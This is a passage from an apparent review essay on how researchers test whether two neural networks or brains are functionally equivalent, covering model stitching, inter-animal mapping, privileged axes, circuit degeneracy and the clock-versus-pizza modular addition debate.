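Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, take a different approach and define what stitching measures. Let *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ be two representations and *Y* the answer that a task requires. The representations are functionally equivalent for *Y* if

*I*(*Z*₂; *Y* | *Z*₁) = *I*(*Z*₁; *Y* | *Z*₂) = 0

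where *I*(*Z*₂; *Y* | *Z*₁) is the information that *Z*₂ adds about *Y* for someone who already has *Z*₁. In other words, neither representation tells us anything about the answer that the other doesn't.

The definition has two conditions, so a single stitch can't establish equivalence. An early layer of a network can always replace a later one if the stitching layer can compute what the layers between them compute, but the later layer may be unable to replace the early one because it has discarded information. The same asymmetry can arise when researchers map one brain's responses onto another's. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions, divide each stitched accuracy by the receiving network's original accuracy, and keep the lower ratio. If one direction preserves 98% of the accuracy and the other 60%, the score is 0.60.

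Researchers can't try every possible stitching layer. Almudévar and Ortega replace ordinary information with usable information, which counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract. They prove that the smallest extra error a stitching layer can achieve measures the usable information about *Y* that the receiver's representation has but the sender's lacks. Two representations may therefore be equivalent if we allow any affine map but not if we allow only rotations.

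Equivalence also depends on the task. Network D, which has only A's first unit, responds to the three stimuli with 1, 0 and 1. It is equivalent to A for reporting the first number of each stimulus but not for reporting both numbers, because it responds identically to the first and third stimuli. Almudévar and Ortega prove that equivalence on a detailed task implies equivalence on any coarser task derived from it, provided the allowed predictors can also perform the coarsening. Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task, so two representations that are equivalent for reconstruction are equivalent for every task whose answer the input determines.

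They tested these relationships on 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. Similarity was usually higher for CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories than for its 100 narrow ones, even though the representations were the same. When one representation could reconstruct the other almost perfectly, stitching nearly always preserved more than 95% of the accuracy, but it often did so when reconstruction was poor too. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives a related upper bound on stitching error that depends on kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA. Similar geometry is therefore good evidence that a swap will work, but the reverse inference is weak.

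On this account, Smith and colleagues' first result is correct. When every 0 is red and every 1 is green, colour and shape carry the same information about the label, so the colour network and the shape network are equivalent for naming these digits. Requiring the swap to work in both directions would not distinguish them, because at some layers it did. A more detailed task, such as naming the colour and the shape of digits on random backgrounds, would distinguish them.

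The account doesn't determine which task to choose. If part of a network is being replaced and the inputs won't change, equivalence on the labelling task may be enough. But if the replacement must also work when colour and shape are no longer correlated, the test has to include such cases, because success on the original images doesn't guarantee success on them.

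## Which differences between individuals should a test of equivalence ignore?

Regression, Procrustes distance and stitching all allow some mapping between two representations, and the result depends on which mappings we allow. Networks A and C differ if we allow only rotations but are the same if we allow any linear map. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) proposed measuring how much freedom to allow instead of choosing it. Researchers would find what kind of mapping is needed to predict one animal's responses from those of another animal of the same species, then require models of the brain to predict an animal's responses through the same kind of mapping.

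### Letting the population decide

Cao and Yamins asked when an artificial network can count as an explanation of how a brain works. The philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan had proposed in 2011 that the variables in an explanatory model must correspond to the parts and activities of the real mechanism, and that the relations among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those parts. Artificial networks seem to fail this requirement because their units don't correspond to particular neurons, but one monkey's neurons don't correspond one to one to another monkey's either. Neuroscientists are therefore trying to explain a population of brains that all differ from one another.

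Cao and Yamins added two conditions to deal with this. The model must perform the task on new inputs, and the mapping from the model to any one animal must be of the same kind as the mapping from one animal to another. If we can predict a neuron in one monkey only from a weighted sum of many neurons in another, we should also accept a weighted sum of the model's units. The model doesn't have to predict an animal better than another animal does. Cao and Yamins also count one brain at two times as two individuals, so the same rule would cover representational drift.

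They provisionally chose linear maps for the higher visual areas, but they expected the right mapping to vary along the visual pathway. Cells in the retina may match almost one to one across animals. In V1, many neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation. Linearly mixing these edge detectors can produce a population that contains none, so the set of allowed mappings for V1 should be narrower than the full set of linear maps.

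The second condition excludes some models that behave correctly. A network with a single enormous hidden layer can approximate what a deep network computes, but mapping that layer to several successive brain areas would require a very different mapping from the one that relates one monkey's brain areas to another's.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of mappings that predicts one individual's responses from another's as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it contains only some of the other's mappings. For example, reorderings of units are a stricter set than rotations and reflections, which are stricter than all linear maps. A stricter set is preferred only if it predicts equally well.

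### Scoring a mapping

No one can search through every possible set of mappings, so Thobani and colleagues compared familiar ones by two tests. A good mapping should accurately predict the responses of the same brain area in another individual. It should also keep different areas apart, since a mapping flexible enough to turn V1 into a face-selective region would tell us little. They combined within-area agreement and between-area separation in a silhouette score. For the responses *i* of one area in one individual, it is

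*s*(*i*) = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average dissimilarity between *i* and the same area in other individuals, and *b* is the average dissimilarity between *i* and all other areas. The score approaches 1 when the same area looks alike in everyone and different areas look different. Some invented numbers show how it can fall at both extremes:

| Mapping | Same area (*a*) | Other areas (*b*) | Silhouette score |
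|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Intermediate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Very flexible | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

Strict mappings are not necessarily better than flexible ones at telling mechanisms apart, although many researchers had assumed that they were better at this and worse at prediction. As the first row shows, a very strict mapping makes different areas look different, but it makes the same area in two individuals look almost as different.

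### Zippering

Thobani and colleagues first tried this on a simulated population, where they could record any unit. The population consisted of copies of an AlexNet variant built to model mouse visual cortex, trained with different seeds for the initial weights and data order. Instead of ReLU, the units used softplus, ln(1 + *e*ᵗ), a smooth function that is always positive, followed by noise that imitates the variability of real neurons. The researchers compared the copies' responses to 10,000 photographs, using 80% to fit each mapping and the rest to test it.

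Linear regression from one copy's unit outputs to another's was only moderately accurate in the middle layers. When fitted to the units' summed inputs, before softplus, a linear map related the copies closely at every layer, so the moderate accuracy may not mean that the copies had learned quite different things. The copies diverged at each nonlinearity and converged again at the next layer's sums, a pattern that Thobani and colleagues call zippering.

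A nonlinearity can break a perfect linear relationship, even between two single units. Suppose a unit in one network receives the inputs −2, 0 and 2 for three stimuli, and a unit in the other receives 2, 0 and −2. Multiplying by −1 turns one set of inputs into the other. After softplus, the responses are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 in the first unit and 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13 in the second, and the best linear fit between them explains only 78% of the variance.

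It is less obvious why the copies converge again. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) points out that an invertible linear map cannot restore a linear relationship that the nonlinearity has broken. The next layer's weights must therefore suppress some of the dimensions in which the copies differ. If so, part of the difference that regression detects after the nonlinearity is activity that the next layer largely discards, which is a good reason for a test of equivalence to ignore it.

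The mapping that Thobani and colleagues built on this finding undoes softplus in the first network, applies a linear map *W*, and then applies softplus again:

predicted response = softplus(*W* softplus⁻¹(*x*)), where softplus⁻¹(*y*) = ln(*eʸ* − 1)

In the two-unit example, *W* is −1 and the prediction is perfect. In the simulated population, the zippering mapping predicted responses much better than linear regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million responses could have learned far more complicated mappings, but it did not predict substantially better than the zippering mapping. The zippering mapping also kept the layers more distinct, as measured by silhouette score.

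Soft matching, which pairs units by the similarity of their responses, was less accurate than regression and had a lower silhouette score. It even made layers 2 and 3 look less alike than layers 2 and 4.

The researchers knew exactly which nonlinearity to undo in the simulation, which gave zippering an advantage. For real brains, they used an approximate version that makes the distribution of responses closer to a bell curve, fits a linear map and then applies an exponential function. This version still beat regression in the simulated population, but by a smaller margin.

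### Mice and people

The ranking was similar in mice but not quite the same in people:

| Population | Responses compared | Most accurate mapping within an area |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with different seeds | Single units, 10,000 photographs | Exact zippering |
| 31 mice | Neurons in six areas, 118 visual stimuli | Approximate zippering |
| People | fMRI voxels in seven areas, 1,000 photographs | Linear regression, with approximate zippering close behind |

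Thobani and colleagues predicted each mouse's neural activity from the pooled neurons of the other mice. Soft matching was the least accurate mapping in both mice and people, and it distinguished brain areas less well than regression did. In the human data, they also tried sparse regression, which gives most units a weight of zero, as a compromise between the two. It predicted activity less accurately than ordinary regression and was worse at distinguishing areas.

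Zippering's advantage in mice suggests that real neurons' nonlinearity shapes the differences between animals, much as softplus did in the simulation. But 118 stimuli are very few for fitting a mapping between large populations of neurons, so the ranking may partly reflect which mappings are easiest to fit, as well as which one best relates the animals.

Thobani and colleagues suspect that fMRI is too coarse to reveal the effect of the nonlinearity in people. If they are right, the mapping that performed best describes how voxels relate across people but could be wrong for the neurons within those voxels. They also had too few photographs to train a highly flexible mapping on the human data, so they couldn't check whether linear regression came close to the best possible accuracy.

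### Mapping in both directions

Researchers usually only predict the brain from the model. A real member of the population would pass in both directions, since we can predict animal 1 from animal 2 and vice versa. Predicting the model from the brain matters because a model may contain everything in the brain area and much else. For example, network D has only A's first unit, so A predicts D perfectly but D can't fully predict A. If D were a brain area, the usual procedure would give A a perfect score. Almudévar and Ortega stitched networks in both directions for a similar reason.

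One of the human comparisons involved topographic networks, whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. Training rewards nearby units for responding alike, and researchers can set the strength of this spatial constraint. Earlier work had found that an intermediate strength best reproduced the layout of human visual cortex. In that work, one-to-one matching had distinguished topographic networks from networks without the constraint, but using linear regression to predict brain responses from the networks had not. When Thobani and colleagues also predicted the networks' units from the brain, regression separated the models strongly, and more so than soft matching did. Networks with an intermediate constraint scored as the most brain-like.

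A second comparison revisited a result by Khosla and Williams, who had compared two convolutional networks and two transformers, all object-recognition models, with three streams of human visual cortex. Linear regression from model to brain ranked the models similarly in every stream. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks fitted the ventral stream, the pathway most closely associated with recognising objects, better than the transformers did, and all four models fitted this stream better than the other two streams. Two-way regression separated the models even more than soft matching.

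However, a wide separation between models doesn't prove that the best-scoring model is the right one. In the mouse data, strict mappings separated models more when predicting the brain from the models, and flexible mappings separated them more when predicting the models from the brain. Averaged over both directions, the separation was roughly the same.

The brain-to-model direction also has problems. Researchers record only some of the neurons, and they correct for noise in the responses they predict but not in those they predict from. A model could score badly because its features are hard to recover from a limited set of noisy voxels, even if the brain area represents those features.

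### Axes that individuals share

Linear mappings, and the zippering mapping built on them, let us mix units freely. If individual units have roles that recur across individuals, a test that uses these mappings ignores this shared structure.

Khosla and Williams tested for such roles by gradually rotating one network away from its own axes and measuring its soft matching score with another network at each step. The score fell steadily. Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the score should have stayed about the same if the axes were arbitrary. The drop appeared with two seeds of one architecture, with two different architectures, and with networks trained on different sets of images, in both early and late layers. Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that random rotations lowered unit matching between seeds.

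Brains seem to have preferred axes too. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, report that the axes are consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also report that these axes have practical advantages, such as fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

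These findings establish that axes aren't arbitrary, but the effect can be small. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran the rotation test on 12 language models, using 627 sentences. They matched each unit of one model to its most similar unit in another and measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for matching:

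| Compared with | Model's own axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Human fMRI, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Human fMRI, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models and in all 12 comparisons with each set of brain data, but over nine tenths of the agreement between models remained after the rotation. Two seeds of one Pythia model agreed more closely than any other pair (0.30), yet rotation lowered their score about as much as it did for different models. De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it scored higher than the models' own axes in essentially every comparison. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

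### Why axes might line up

The usual argument for ignoring linear maps is that the next layer can absorb any such map into its weights. Khosla and Williams reply that this argument leaves out the nonlinearity, which acts on each unit separately and so makes some axes different from others.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, looked for a practical benefit of shared axes by training 180 networks on CIFAR-10. They rewarded some networks for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The matching networks were more accurate whichever layer the reward applied to, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. This result is suggestive, but a network can lower its soft-matching score by distorting its overall geometry as well as by rotating its axes, and the distortion alone could have reduced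 accuracy.

Yamins and Nayebi proved that, under certain conditions, two networks that match linearly must also match unit by unit. Suppose that one linear map relates two ReLU networks' summed inputs at one layer, and another relates them at the next. When a unit's input crosses 0, its output changes from flat to sloping. This change in slope carries over to the next layer's summed inputs, and an invertible linear map can't remove it. The second network must therefore change slope at exactly the same place, which requires a unit whose input is a rescaled copy of the first unit's input.

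The argument applies only to units whose nonlinearity affects the task. If the easiest solution to the task needs *m* such units in a layer of width *d*, then at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the layer's units must match. For example, if the task needs at least 60 such units in a layer of 100, at least 60% of the units must match. Another theorem assumes only a linear match between the two networks' last layers. If neither network has redundant units, then, except in rare cases, all the earlier layers also match, unit by unit.

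If hard tasks make the loosest and strictest comparisons agree, the choice between them hardly matters, and Yamins and Nayebi call the search for the right measure "a bit moot". Thobani and colleagues' simulated population doesn't yet show that agreement. Linear maps related those networks closely before every nonlinearity, and for softplus units the theorem implies that matched units respond identically, so soft matching should have worked well. It did worse than regression.

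The theorems could still be correct, because the linear relationships were only approximate and the networks may have contained redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi have versions of the theorems for approximate matches, but they haven't calculated the constants that determine how much mismatch these versions allow. They also acknowledge that researchers still have to test whether real networks and brains are free of redundancy.

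### Stricter matching without forced pairs

Soft matching may do badly partly because it must find a partner for every unit, including noisy ones. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, let some units go unmatched. They simulated a target population of 100 units and two candidate models. Model 1 contained all 100 of the target's units plus 60 units of pure noise, while model 2 had 100 units, of which only 80 matched the target:

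| Method | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |

Partial soft matching selected the right model where ordinary soft matching had selected the wrong one. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the partial version to two people's visual cortex, the voxels it left out tended to have unreliable responses. In two ResNet-18 networks with different seeds, units that matched well responded most strongly to similar images, while unmatched units did not.

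This weakens the case against unit matching in brain data. It weakens it less for the simulated networks, because Thobani and colleagues could average away most of the noise over repeated presentations. Discarding the worst matches also tends to raise the score, so a high partial score has to be reported with the share of units it covers.

One can also keep regression but restrict its weights. In a case study of responses to faces and scenes, *A case for sparse positive alignment of neural systems* found that ordinary linear fits to the brain did not distinguish aligned axes from misaligned ones, and it recommends more constrained mappings. Thobani and colleagues tried such constraints in sparse regressions, with and without requiring all weights to be positive, but these predicted people less well.

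Thobani and colleagues accept that preferred axes exist and propose restricting the zippering mapping so that its linear step mixes units only within subspaces determined by those axes. The mapping might, for instance, freely mix two groups of face-selective neurons but not mix them with place-selective neurons. This would be stricter than the full zippering mapping but looser than soft matching. No one has yet estimated these subspaces, so we don't know whether the restricted mapping would predict as well as the full one.

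### Problems with the population standard

The standard depends on who belongs to the population. Suppose the population is A and B, which differ only by a rotation. Rotations are then enough to predict each perfectly from the other, so C, whose first unit responds three times as strongly as A's, fails the test. If we add an individual whose first unit responds twice as strongly as A's, the mappings must include stretching, and C may pass. Likewise, a standard based on one strain of laboratory mice could be stricter than one based on all mice. Biology alone doesn't determine which population a researcher should use.

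Taken literally, the definition also leads to a set of mappings that would be useless for a new animal. The smallest set that relates 31 mice to one another needs only one mapping for each ordered pair, or 930 in all. In practice, researchers avoid this problem by considering only general families of mappings, such as rotations or linear maps, but the answer then depends on which families they try.

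A population would also seem more uniform than it is if it were tested only on images whose features always occur together. In Smith and colleagues' coloured digits, colour and shape always went together, so a mapping could predict the responses of an individual that used one from those of an individual that used the other.

Networks with different seeds may also be a poor model of a biological population, as Thobani and colleagues acknowledge. Their simulated individuals shared an architecture and a set of training images, whereas animals differ in their genes, experience and number of neurons. The similar ranking of mappings in mice is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that mice differ from one another for the same reasons that the networks do.

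Even a perfectly estimated standard would describe what is typical of a population, which may not be what matters for function. Cao and Yamins object that a linear map can make a few face-selective neurons count as many, and so change the make-up of a brain area in ways not seen across real brains. But Yamins and Nayebi treat the number of copies of a unit as irrelevant to the task. Both views can be right, because animals may resemble one another in ways that the task doesn't require.

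A test can also ignore differences that matter. A linear map can stretch one person's geometry to match another's, so a test that allows such maps may ignore the individual differences that Charest and colleagues found to predict people's own judgements of similarity. Ignoring those differences may be acceptable in a model of a typical person, but not in a model of one particular person's perception.

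Finally, a mapping that predicts activity accurately may miss activity that the system uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that networks can represent simple features more strongly and more consistently than complex ones. Suppose that a simple feature accounts for 95% of the variance in a population's activity and a complex one for 5%, and that behaviour depends equally on both. A mapping between two individuals that captures only the simple feature would explain 95% of the variance, even if they compute the complex feature in entirely different ways.

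## Can individuals solve the same task with different algorithms?

Two individuals could solve a task with different algorithms even if the neural activity of one maps closely onto that of the other. They would then not be functionally equivalent in the strictest sense, which requires the same algorithm. Researchers have looked for such differences in simulated lobster circuits, rats and small artificial networks.

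### One rhythm from many circuits

A small cluster of neurons in lobsters produces the pyloric rhythm, a movement pattern in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. A pacemaker fires first and inhibits the other two types, LP and PY. As they recover, LP fires, followed by PY.

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated 20,250,000 versions of a three-neuron model of this circuit. They gave each of its seven synapses one of five or six strengths, starting from zero, and combined these with five or six versions of each neuron. In 4,047,375 versions (20%), the neurons burst in the right order. To find those with realistic timing, they measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as its period and the length of each burst. In 452,516 versions (2.2%), all 15 features were within two standard deviations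 of the lobsters' average.

Among these realistic circuits, six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to maximal strength. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Prinz and colleagues also selected groups of a few hundred circuits whose rhythms differed from a chosen example by less than 10% on every feature. Within each group, most synapse strengths still covered their whole range. Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different systems perform the same function.

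Circuits with different synapse strengths may still use the same algorithm. In many of these circuits, the pacemaker may inhibit both followers, with one recovering first. But a circuit can't rely on a synapse it lacks, so some of the circuits must produce the rhythm through different connections from others.

All of this variation was in a model. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether databases of simulated circuits can adequately show how much real circuits vary. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that a lobster's circuit must also work when chemicals modulate its neurons, which could rule out many of the combinations. Disturbing a circuit may also reveal differences that don't appear in its normal output. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that injecting current into a neuron can shift the timing of a rhythm and so reveal how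 strongly the neurons are connected.

### How rats ignore irrelevant sounds

Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, found differences in computation among real animals. They played rats 1.3-second trains of sound pulses. Each pulse came from the left or right and was high or low in pitch. A cue at the start of each trial indicated whether the rat had to report the more common side or the more common pitch, so the rat had to add up one kind of evidence and ignore the other. Most rats learned the task in two to five months.

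Pagan and colleagues assumed that the brain keeps a running total as a position along a line in the space of neural activity, the choice axis. A pulse pushes the activity in some direction *i*, often off the line, and the activity then settles back onto it at a new position. The total shift along the line is the dot product *s*·*i*, where the "selection vector" *s* describes how the local circuit converts a push into a shift. A pulse has to shift the total more when its feature is relevant, so *i* or *s* must change with the context. The difference between contexts is

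Δ(*s*·*i*) = *s̄*·Δ*i* + Δ*s*·*ī*

where Δ is the difference between contexts and a bar marks the average over them. The first term also splits in two, because the input can change along the choice axis or at right angles to it. That gives three mechanisms, and any network that solves the task in this way uses one of them or a mixture.

In this invented example, the first coordinate is the position on the choice axis. A relevant pulse should end up adding 1 to the total, and an irrelevant pulse should add 0:

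| What changes with context | Relevant pulse | Irrelevant pulse | Immediate shift (relevant, irrelevant) | Final shift (relevant, irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input along the choice axis | *i* = (1, 0), *s* = (1, 1) | *i* = (0, 0), *s* = (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Input at right angles to it | *i* = (0, 1), *s* = (1, 1) | *i* = (0, 0), *s* = (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Selection vector | *i* = (0, 1), *s* = (1, 1) | *i* = (0, 1), *s* = (1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

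All three mechanisms produce the same final shift, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Averaged neural activity didn't distinguish them either. Pagan and colleagues built recurrent networks with many mixtures of the three, and all the networks produced average trajectories through activity space that resembled those of the rats.

The immediate shifts do differ, so the researchers measured responses to individual pulses. They recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats and estimated, moment by moment, how a pulse's effect on the choice axis differed between contexts. In some cases the difference appeared at once, and in others it grew gradually. The timing varied widely between rats, and even between side and pitch in the same rat.

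The theory also predicts a difference in behaviour. If the effect of context is gradual, an early pulse has time to count differently in the two contexts, but a pulse just before the decision has too little. If the effect is immediate, the timing of the pulse shouldn't matter. Pagan and colleagues therefore expected a negative correlation between the slopes of the neural effect and the corresponding behavioural effect. They found a correlation of −0.73, using pulses from different halves of the trial for the two slopes.

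This is good evidence that rats can perform equally well with different computations, though it comes from only seven animals. The test also can't distinguish the second mechanism from the third, because researchers can't observe the selection vector directly. And the rats mixed the mechanisms in different proportions, so they don't fall into distinct types.

Pagan and colleagues also trained 1,000 recurrent networks on the task from different starting weights. Most relied mainly on changes in the selection vector. Variation between seeds can therefore be much smaller than variation between animals.

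### Fixed points in recurrent networks

A fixed point of a recurrent network is a pattern of activity that reproduces itself at each time step as long as the input stays the same. For example, a single unit that updates its activity *h* by the rule

*h* → tanh(2*h*)

has fixed points at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. Any positive starting value moves towards 0.96 and any negative one towards −0.96, so the unit can store one yes-or-no fact. It stays at 0 only if nothing disturbs it. A network that has to remember *N* such facts typically forms 2ᴺ stable fixed points, one for each combination.

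*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) compared networks with different architectures and activation functions on three tasks. Representational geometry varied considerably, but the layout of the fixed points varied far less. These networks therefore had similar mechanisms despite their different geometries, unlike Pagan and colleagues' networks, which had similar average trajectories but different mechanisms. The fixed-point comparison worked only for networks with the same number of fixed points, but the vast majority met this condition.

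Dynamical similarity analysis, which Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares how activity evolves without first locating fixed points. It expands each network's activity into more dimensions and fits a linear rule *A* that predicts each time step from the previous one. The distance between two networks is

*d* = min ‖*A*ₓ − *CA*ᵧ*C*⁻¹‖

where *C* ranges over all rotations and reflections. Suppose that the activity of two networks moves around the same circle, by 30 degrees per step in one and by 90 degrees in the other. The circles match perfectly, but no *C* turns one rule into the other, and the distance is 1.41.

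Huang and Rajan used this distance to test what makes seeds more or less alike. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds per condition. Harder tasks made the networks more alike in their dynamics and in their performance on sequences longer than those in training, but less alike in their weights. Larger networks and regularisation, which constrains the weights during training, increased similarity in all three. None of these effects held consistently for representations, which Huang and Rajan compared using a form of canonical correlation analysis, so similar dynamics across seeds do not imply similar geometry.

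Training may also make fixed points look more necessary than they are. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, networks that were required to differ from earlier solutions solved every task without stable fixed points. They kept the information in patterns of activity that changed over time, and sometimes did better than ordinary networks in difficult new conditions.

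Even ordinary training can produce different mechanisms. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical training settings. A network's activity on familiar stimuli partly predicted which type of solution it had learned. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, the starting weights determined whether a network switched between rhythms by changing the rhythms' strength or by making them interfere with each other.

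### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute about whether networks share an algorithm concerns modular addition, in which sums wrap around, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle and appeared to find the sum in one of two ways.

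The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. To add angles, a network can use identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

This requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do.

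The pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point is near the centre, in the direction of 15 degrees. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Finding the line requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily.

The weakness of the pizza algorithm is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 share this midpoint, although their sums are 8 and 10. The strength of the correct answer in the output is therefore 1 for the clock algorithm but |cos(15° × (*a* − *b*))| for the pizza algorithm:

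| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle isn't opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a transformer with fixed attention. When they isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. In a standard transformer, the strength of the correct answer depended much less on the distance between the two numbers. As they increased the influence of attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock. The contrast is therefore mainly between architectures rather than seeds. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers used circles at all, and the study left the other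 solutions largely unexplained.

### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 fits both.

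In the networks, each circle provides a vaguer clue, which favours a set of candidates that lie close together on that circle. Added together, the clues from several circles clearly favour one candidate. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found the predicted kinds of units in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They accept that pizza and clock circuits may compute the clues differently, and compare this to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store the data differently.

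In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the two kinds of network also share their geometry. They examined one pizza and one clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, the summed inputs to the first layer of ReLU units formed a filled disc for each circle, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance. Averaging would produce such a disc, whereas a pure clock would place the points around the edge of a circle. After training 703 networks of each architecture, they concluded that the pure clock doesn't occur in practice.

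Their own figures leave some room for disagreement. They measured how far apart the architectures were on two properties. One was which pair of numbers activates each unit most strongly. The other was gradient symmetry, a measure from Zhong and colleagues of whether small changes to the two numbers' representations affect the output in the same way, as averaging would imply. For comparison, they included a network that receives the two numbers separately:

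| Property | Fixed and standard attention | Fixed attention and separate inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating pair | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Gradient symmetry | 0.78 | 1.35 |

The two transformers were nearly the same on the first property, but the gap between them on gradient symmetry was more than half as large as the gap to the network with separate inputs.

That third network has a different geometry. It keeps each number's position on a separate circle, and together the positions form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. A linear regression could predict the disc perfectly from the torus, but the disc would explain only half of the torus's variance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still regard the networks as computing the same map through different intermediate representations. That is reasonable, but it makes their criterion for a shared solution looser than shared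 geometry.

Not all researchers have adopted the unified account. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still describes clock and pizza as distinct solutions, while *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both accounts.

### How finely to describe an algorithm

Much of the dispute is about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm:

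| Description of the algorithm | Do the networks share it? |
|---|---|
| Combine clues from several circles | Yes, in the networks McCracken and colleagues studied |
| Compute each clue by averaging or by adding angles | Disputed |
| Use a particular set of circles | No, the set varies between training runs |

Philosophers call a function multiply realised when different mechanisms can carry it out. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* relates this idea to networks that give the same outputs in training. Modular addition is multiply realised if averaging and adding angles count as different mechanisms and both occur. If we describe the mechanism only as combining clues, it has one realisation across these networks. The same choice of description arises with the lobster circuits, which may share the sequence of inhibition and recovery but differ in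 which synapses produce it.

McCracken and colleagues discuss this using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how its physical parts carry this out. They place the solution their networks share at the first level, although they call it an algorithm. Networks that agree at that level could still use different steps. But McCracken and colleagues claim more than correct addition, which a network could also achieve by memorising every sum in a table, without combining any clues.

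The right amount of detail in a description depends on what it has to predict. When Zhong and colleagues kept only three circles in each network, the network with fixed attention fell to 91.4% accuracy while the standard one stayed at 100%. A description that treats the two networks as identical can't predict this difference, even if it correctly predicts the intact networks' answers.

### Exchanging internal variables

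Removing circles is an intervention, in which researchers change something inside a system and observe the effect. An interchange intervention tests whether the system performs one particular step. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used interchange interventions to compare language networks with explicit causal models of their task.

Suppose that a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. It might first compute *x* + *y* and then add *z*, or first compute *y* + *z* and then add *x*. The outputs are always the same. To tell the two algorithms apart, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 7), then copies the activity thought to hold the intermediate sum from the second run into the first:

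| Intermediate sum | Value copied from the second run | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes interchange intervention accuracy as a measure of how closely the network's outputs then match those of the proposed algorithm. If two networks score high for the same algorithm and low for the alternatives, that is evidence that both carry out that algorithm's steps.

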